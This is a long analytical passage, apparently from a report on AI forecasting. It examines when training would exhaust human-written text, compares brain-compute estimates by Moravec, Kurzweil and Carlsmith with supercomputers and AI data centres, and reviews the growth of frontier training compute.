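Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has produced the most detailed estimate of how much text is available for training. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text written by people exists and when training would use all of it. They updated both estimates in 2024.

They started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. From Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, they estimated that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text. At four bytes per token, those central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they used the number of internet users to estimate how much text people have ever put online,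 including on pages that search engines cannot reach, and got 3,100 trillion tokens.

Much of this text is repetitive or of poor quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. That leaves between 51 trillion and 204 trillion tokens of the median stock. They multiplied this by three to five because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in a summary also titled *Will we run out of data?*, put the result at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is an "effective" stock that counts repeated training on the same text, though people often quote it as the amount of text that exists.

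At four bytes a token, the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens takes up 1.2 petabytes. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026) presents an IDC estimate that the world generated 6.9 petabytes every second in 2025, or about 218 zettabytes over the year. At that rate, the world generates 1.2 petabytes in less than a fifth of a second, and the effective stock equals about one part in 180 million of a year's data. The raw stock of 510 trillion tokens equals about one part in 107 million. If usable text counts only once, the share falls to between one part in 270 million and one in a billion.

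The stock also grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated its growth at 0% to 10% a year, partly because the number of internet users was growing by only 2% to 4% a year and the average user did not seem to be writing more. Training datasets grew much faster, by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024.

### When training would use the whole stock

According to Fortune (2024), Meta claims to have trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion tokens is 20 times as large. If datasets double every year, they will reach that size in 2028, after ln 20 / ln 2 = 4.3 years. The square-root rule requires yearly doubling if compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Fortune gives from Epoch's work. At their historical growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, datasets would get there in 3.4 years. Uncertainty about the stock matters more than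 this difference in growth rates. With yearly doubling, a stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 2.7 years and one of 1,000 trillion would last 6.1.

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand. One extends the past growth of datasets, and the other estimates dataset size from expected compute. Their median date was 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. By then, the largest training run would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

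These dates assume that developers follow the 20-to-1 ratio, but they often don't. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train a small model on a great deal of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train the models they deploy at the ratio that is best for training alone. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, about ten times the standard ratio. Epoch projects that developers will use up the stock in 2027 if they exceed the ratio fivefold, and in 2025 if they exceed it a hundredfold.

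An earlier version of the forecast has already failed. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected training to use all high-quality text by 2024. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of good text came from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Together these changes multiplied the estimated supply by 10 to 25, which postpones exhaustion by 2.6 to 3.7 years if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, and accounts for most of the move from 2024 to 2028. The correction came from learning how to use text whose amount had hardly changed, which is a reason to treat the new date with similar caution.

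### Using the same text better

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, ran about 400 experiments with models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. Their largest model ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after a single pass through 178 billion. They summarised the results in a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

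D' = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes through the same text are then worth as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and an unlimited number is worth 16 times as much.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a somewhat faster decline. In their main experiments, a token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about five passes for models trained near the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, and after about ten for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. Five passes in the first case are therefore worth one pass through three times as much new text, and ten passes in the second are worth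 one pass through 5.5 times as much. This fits the multiplier of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues used, although Chai and Xiong's largest model had only 2 billion parameters.

They also found that repeating data can make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass ended with a higher loss, which Muennighoff's formula cannot represent. When they held the text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If this pattern holds at much larger sizes, developers cannot simply keep enlarging their models and repeating the same text.

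Better filtering makes each remaining token more useful but discards text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment by Marion and colleagues in which a model did best after the researchers discarded half of an already filtered dataset, leaving 10% of the original. This helped less than tripling the amount of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the source was noisy. Mixing Python code into English text helped more, and effectively doubled the number of useful tokens even on tests of ordinary language.

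Spending more compute on each token may help more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes with larger models, stronger regularisation (methods that stop a model from memorising its examples) and ensembling (pooling the predictions of separately trained models). Extrapolated to unlimited compute, this recipe matched the baseline's loss with 5.17 times less data. Training a single model one eighth the size of the ensemble to imitate it kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling. The experiment used 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what Llama 3 used. The paper predicts that the advantage persists with larger datasets, which is plausible but rests on a long extrapolation.

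### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are worth about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as 30 tokens. Even if all of this taught a model as much as text does, it would make the raw stock only 4.2 times larger, which would delay a shortage by about 20 months if demand grew 2.4-fold a year. They conclude that images and video cannot prevent a shortage by themselves. Scientific data could be far larger, and forecasts for genomics alone range from 2 to 40 exabytes a year. But the size of these datasets doesn't show how useful they would be for training, since a model that learns to predict DNA sequences may learn little about law or engineering.

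Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half, and call it a grave violation of users' privacy. Paying people to write more also looks unpromising. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

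### Synthetic data

Models can write text much faster than people. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is less clear whether another model can learn much from such text.

The main danger is model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose the variety of human writing. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. If it doesn't appear, a model that learns only from those documents will probably never produce it, and its successors cannot recover it. Common phrases survive, so the text becomes more uniform with every generation. Errors can also accumulate. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes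 an experiment in which a language model that Meta released in 2022 got worse when trained on AI-written text.

Developers can keep the original human text in the training mix, so that rare phrases remain available to every later model. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more diverse, reduced the damage from synthetic data. This is good evidence that synthetic data need not ruin a model, but it does not show that another trillion synthetic tokens are as useful as a trillion new human ones. Villalobos and colleagues also cite work in which repeated training on synthetic data brought diminishing or even negative returns.

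Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. For example, developers can generate many mathematical proofs or pieces of code and keep the proofs that are valid and the code that passes its tests. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses such checks during training. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go this way by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Nobody had to supply examples of good play, and AlphaZero could produce new games for as long as there was compute to run them.

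This kind of data takes a lot of compute. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens the model generated. If the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. Ordinary training, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore eases the shortage of text but requires more compute, as well as people or programs to create tasks at the right level of difficulty.

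It also favours abilities whose results are easy to check. A test suite can check a program in seconds, but no comparable check exists for a legal strategy or a company's five-year plan. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether success in mathematics, programming and games would carry over to fields where checking is harder. This is a serious gap for forecasts of human-level AI, which is defined as covering nearly all cognitive work.

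### Whether data now limits frontier training

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that AI training has exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". Such claims are difficult to check because the developers of many leading models do not publish the size of their datasets. Villalobos and colleagues had to infer dataset sizes of about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from estimates of the models' compute.

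Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a different explanation for why the growth of pretraining (the initial training on text) paused after GPT-4. It reports that companies ran short of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, and found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 for all its work. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 800,000 chips for months.

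The scaling law supports this explanation. At the standard ratio, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the effective stock. At five times that ratio, the run would still use only 129 trillion. Chips were therefore likely to limit a run of that size before text did, at least in English. Most languages are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering a large multilingual collection leaves only about 100 million tokens in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

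Research from 2025 and 2026 treats scarce text as a practical problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* starts from the observation that compute grows much faster than web text, and Chai and Xiong write that developers increasingly repeat data. This suggests that text is now scarce enough to affect how developers train models, but not that the largest models have stopped improving for lack of it, since repeating data a few times works almost as well as using new data.

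### The effect on timelines

IDC expects the world's data to grow 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2029, or about 25% a year. The stock of human text grows at less than half that rate, so growth in total data is a poor guide to growth in useful training data.

A shortage of text could make forecasts that extend the growth of compute too early, because the scaling law assumes that data grows too. If every substitute failed and datasets stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still enlarge their models, but the loss would never fall below E plus the data term. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains from enlarging models would equal those of about a hundredfold increase in compute with enough data. The corrected constants give 56-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is about three years of ordinary progress, although the gains would come more and more slowly.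 A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 would therefore change little, while one that relies on compute growing through the 2030s would lose most of its basis.

Substitutes that only multiply the stock of data by a fixed amount delay the shortage briefly, because demand grows so fast. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the useful tokens with code delays the shortage by about ten months, and learning from 5.17 times less data delays it by less than two years. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning could help for longer because their supply grows with compute. Villalobos and colleagues expect that some combination of new data and better methods will probably overcome the shortage. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. If generated data works only where programs can check the answers, AI could continue to improve quickly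 at mathematics and programming while its progress in other work slowed, and the date of human-level AI would depend on the slower fields.

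## Comparing computers with the human brain

Computing power is the other main input to AI, and forecasters used it to predict when human-level AI would arrive decades before running out of training text became a concern. Many of them used the human brain to estimate how much computing power would be needed. The brain is a physical system that does human-level cognitive work, so a computer that performs as many operations per second should be fast enough to do the same work, given the right program. To predict when computers would reach that speed, forecasters often extended the trend in how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys.

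### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and programmers had already written machine-vision software that does some of the same work. His calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) has three steps:

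1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

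The last step is the most doubtful. Moravec scaled by volume, but his article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neuron count would lower the estimate to 10^12. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in lighting.

Moravec used chess to check the estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth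 would have seemed just as plausible.

To estimate when computers would match the human brain, Moravec plotted how much speed $1,000 had bought in 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. He chose $1,000 because he thought a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only when it cost less than a human. In 1990, $1,000 bought a million instructions a second, so it had to buy 10^8 times as many, which takes 26.6 doublings. That would take until 2017 if speed doubled every 12 months, as Moravec saw in the late 1990s, until 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, as in the 1980s, and until 2043 if it doubled every two years, as in the post-war decades. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s.

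His earlier forecasts had given other dates, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast | Brain's speed (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

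Moravec's forecast date became more than 40 years later, only partly because the threshold rose a hundredfold. In 1974, he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. When no government started one, he began to wait for the hardware to become cheap.

### Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power directly from its parts. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, although Kurzweil called his own estimate "conservatively high".

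Kurzweil's best-known dates have changed little. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2019, and his 2001 essay gives both 2020 and 2023. His Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) predicts that the software of intelligence will be largely mastered by 2029. A critical essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

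Kurzweil's other date is 2045, for the "singularity", when technical change becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. He derived it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by expecting $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, as many as he attributed to all human brains together. A trillion dollars would then buy a billion times as much. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

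These dates rest on a theory of why computing gets cheaper. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil considers it one case of a broader "law of accelerating returns", in which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculating machines from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend had continued through four changes of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

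His model has two equations:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂NV

V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount spent on computing. If N is constant, W grows at a rate proportional to its size, and V rises exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, V rises as a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate grows exponentially. The essay's printed solution is wrong because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the equations do lead to a double exponential. The model's weak point is its assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing done. Kurzweil gives no separate measurement of knowledge, so the fit to past prices cannot confirm this assumption.

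He fitted this curve to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In the formula, the computing speed that $1,000 buys doubles every 4.1 years in 1900, every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months in 2020. It reaches about 10^15 calculations per second in 2020 and 2 × 10^16 in 2023. In 2020, a V100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP per second, so $1,000 bought about 10^13, a hundredth of the formula's figure. Gaming cards offered more speed per dollar, which narrows the gap. Computing had become thousands of times cheaper since 2000, but on this comparison its price fell more slowly than the formula predicts.

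Critics have also accused Kurzweil of selecting data that fit his law, mainly in a different plot, which shows the intervals between major events shrinking steadily from the origin of life to the personal computer. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied by plotting events from 15 lists that other people had compiled, and found the same trend. This is a good answer to Myers's objection, but the compilers may all share a bias, since people remember recent events in more detail and may therefore list them more closely together. The plot of computer prices is better supported. Its 49 machines were chosen for being "famous", which is a loose criterion, but the trend in Moravec's larger collection curves upwards in the same way.

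### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), summarised in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), is a much more careful study of the brain's speed. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform. The minimum could be lower, just as a better-designed bridge might need fewer bricks than an existing one.

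| Method | Evidence | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use and the physics of computing | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
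| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | From 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. He estimates that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives his range of 10^13 to 10^17. Most of the disagreement with Kurzweil comes from the firing rate. If each of Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carried 0.1 to 1 signals a second instead of performing 200 calculations, his total would fall to between 10^13 and 10^14.

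The functional method generalises what Moravec did. Carlsmith took a program that classifies images using 10^9 FLOP per image and assumed that people recognise ten images a second, which gives 10^10 FLOP per second. In his middle case, fully human performance needs 100 times more, and the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up", and the estimate shows only that the mechanistic range is probably not far too low.

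The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, the brain could perform no more than that many FLOP per second. But the brain may not compute with operations like FLOP, so Carlsmith does not treat the figure as a strict upper bound. The communication estimates come from other people, and he did not check them.

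Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 at below 10%. These are personal judgments, and he warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. There is little evidence from neuroscience to check his estimates against. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe in full, but still failed to recover how it processes information.

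### Which estimates computers have passed

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations at 64-bit precision, which suits scientific work. AI programs can run at lower precision, which makes chips faster. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and has sold for roughly $30,000. It is still a common unit for counting AI computing power.

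| Estimate for the brain | FLOP per second | Year the fastest listed supercomputer passed it | Cost at H100 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), and the bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 2002 | $300 |
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | 2005 | $3,000 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2008 | $30,000 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10^16 | 2013 | $600,000 |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | 2018 | $3 million |
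| Carlsmith: less than 10% likely to be too little | 10^21 | Not passed | $30 billion |

The cost column treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as equivalent, which is only roughly right. On that basis, matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power costs three times his target of $1,000, and matching Kurzweil's estimate costs 600 times his target. Using gaming cards brings both costs closer to the targets.

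The fastest machine on the list is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, which achieved 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about 80% of its theoretical peak (TOP500, 2026). That is 22 times the top of Carlsmith's main range but 1/455 of 10^21 FLOP per second. Lower precision would not close that gap. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that mixed precision makes LineShine only 3.6 times faster.

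AI data centres have gone further. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s across the two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. At 10^15 FLOP per second per H100, the two sites together have about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, twice Carlsmith's high figure. All the sites that Epoch tracks have the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second, more than even the figure from the limit method.

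These totals make the computers look more capable than they are, because they add up the peak speeds of chips that may be working on separate jobs, and Carlsmith's figures ignore delays from memory and communication. On HPCG, a test that depends heavily on moving data, LineShine scored 22 petaflops, or 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is 1% of its headline speed and barely above Kurzweil's estimate for one brain.

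Kurzweil held that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's speed would shift his dates by only a few years. Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000, which computing power would take 13 years to cover if it doubled every year and 27 years if it doubled every two years. Extending the range up to 10^21 raises the 27 years to 53.

### Running a mind and training one

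If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the fastest supercomputer had enough raw speed for human-level AI in 2008. No machine came close to human-level AI then or for many years afterwards, so hardware on this scale was not enough by itself. Kurzweil had already called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" in 2001. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he described the hardware forecast as widely accepted and the software as the controversial part.

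He preferred to get the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its design. He also expected programs to learn by reading, which is much closer to how developers make language models. But such programs have to be trained, and a forecast based on the brain's running speed leaves out the computing power needed for training.

Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Running it on ten images a second requires a computer that performs 10^11 FLOP per second. The same computer would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train it. An organisation can therefore own a machine fast enough to run a human-level program long before it has enough computing power to train one.

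Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the results into every robot. But he based his forecast date on the price of the computer that runs the program. A threshold based on training compute answers the objection more directly, because training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Cotra's biological anchors report used Carlsmith's estimates to set such a threshold.

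### Whether cheap computing produced the methods

Moravec's best defence is that software also depends on hardware. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an extract from *Robot*, begins by claiming that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". On this view, researchers find good methods by trial and error, and they can only try methods that their computers can run. Cheap computing would then lead to the software needed for intelligent machines, after some delay.

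Moravec's evidence was the slow progress of early AI. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second. Funding fell, and as hardware became cheaper, researchers bought more computers instead of faster ones. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars over long distances. Chess programs, which had access to much larger machines throughout, had improved steadily for 40 years.

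Moravec also noticed that faster computers changed which methods worked best. At a million instructions a second, carefully hand-coded vision programs worked best, but at 100 million, programs that adjusted their own parameters did better. He expected learning to become more important as computers improved.

Progress since 2012 supports him on this point. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using central methods that dated from the 1980s. Its developers trained it in about a week on two gaming graphics cards, using roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The same training would have taken about 16,000 years on a computer that performed a million operations a second, and over 30 years at the 500 million a second that Moravec reported for 1998. Researchers with such computers could not have done the experiment once, let alone repeated it with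 variations. Later scaling laws, including the one by Hoffmann and colleagues, also show performance improving predictably with more compute and data.

AlexNet needed ImageNet's labelled images as well as better hardware, and later systems used designs invented after 2012. Progress also caused some of the growth in computing power, because companies bought far more of it once the methods had started to work. A correlation between compute and progress therefore overstates how much of the progress came from cheaper chips.

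The defence also does not justify treating the brain's computing power as a threshold. AlexNet's two graphics cards had a combined speed of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. If useful methods appear gradually as computing gets cheaper, human-level AI could come well before or well after computers reach the brain's estimated speed.

Moravec's economic assumption has held up less well than his view of software. In 1998, he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at lower cost, so AI would have to wait until a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000. At H100 prices, the chips in the two largest AI sites would cost about $64 billion. Companies pay so much because a trained model can be copied, as Moravec himself noted, and so can serve millions of customers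 at once. The date of human-level AI therefore depends less on the price of a single computer than on how much developers can spend on training.

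## The growth of training compute and what could slow it

Since 2010, developers have increased the compute in their largest training runs by a factor of four to five a year. Most of that growth has come from higher spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate for long.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Researchers estimate a model's training compute in two ways. If they know the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, they multiply the two together and then by six, because training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

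Meta has published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so the first method gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Meta used 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could have performed at most 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 37%, which is normal. Someone who knew only the chips and the dates, and guessed a utilisation of 30% to 50%, would have estimated between 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, those estimates differ by less than five months of growth.

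Chip-hours also give a rough cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At those prices, the 27.6 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B would cost between $41 million and $83 million.

Estimates for closed models are less reliable. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Slowdown After 2028* says the run used about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and it is rumoured to have lasted about 100 days. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at 32% of their peak speed on average. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed any of the inputs.

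### How fast training compute has grown

In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. In a 2022 Epoch AI study, Sevilla and colleagues found much slower growth for "notable" models, about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022. They counted a model as notable if it was highly cited, set a record, mattered historically or had many users. Epoch repeated the study in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates.

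| Models | Period | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
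| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models each estimate includes. Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year because they started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. They caught up around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and their growth then slowed to about the general rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017, used so much compute to simulate games that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. An estimate made in 2018 was therefore likely to be too high. If OpenAI's rate had continued from GPT-3, the largest training run at GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 14 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

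Epoch tested its own rates in the same way. Growth of four to five times a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP predicts between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, and GPT-4 falls in the middle. But Epoch had fitted those rates to data that included GPT-4. A forecaster who knew only the models released before GPT-3 would have found 3.2-fold annual growth among notable models and 6.9-fold among the ten largest. Those rates predict between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a nearly ninefold range that still includes GPT-4.

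More recently, Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run it knows of is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by an average of 4.3-fold a year.

The series has very few data points after that. The leading closed models of 2026 have no published training compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on closed models as limited from early 2025 onwards. Extending fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for late 2026, but this estimate assumes that the trend holds.

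Epoch can still estimate how much compute a company has in total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch converts these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. That fits the older trend in training runs, although these totals also include the compute OpenAI uses for research and serving customers.

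### Chips, prices and longer runs

Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. The factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold that Epoch measures directly, because different figures are missing for different models.

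Growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and cheaper computing. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1. This cost reflects longer runs, since they use the chips for more time. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.2-fold annual growth in compute, or 4.2-fold at the top of the cost range. On the central figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the rest.

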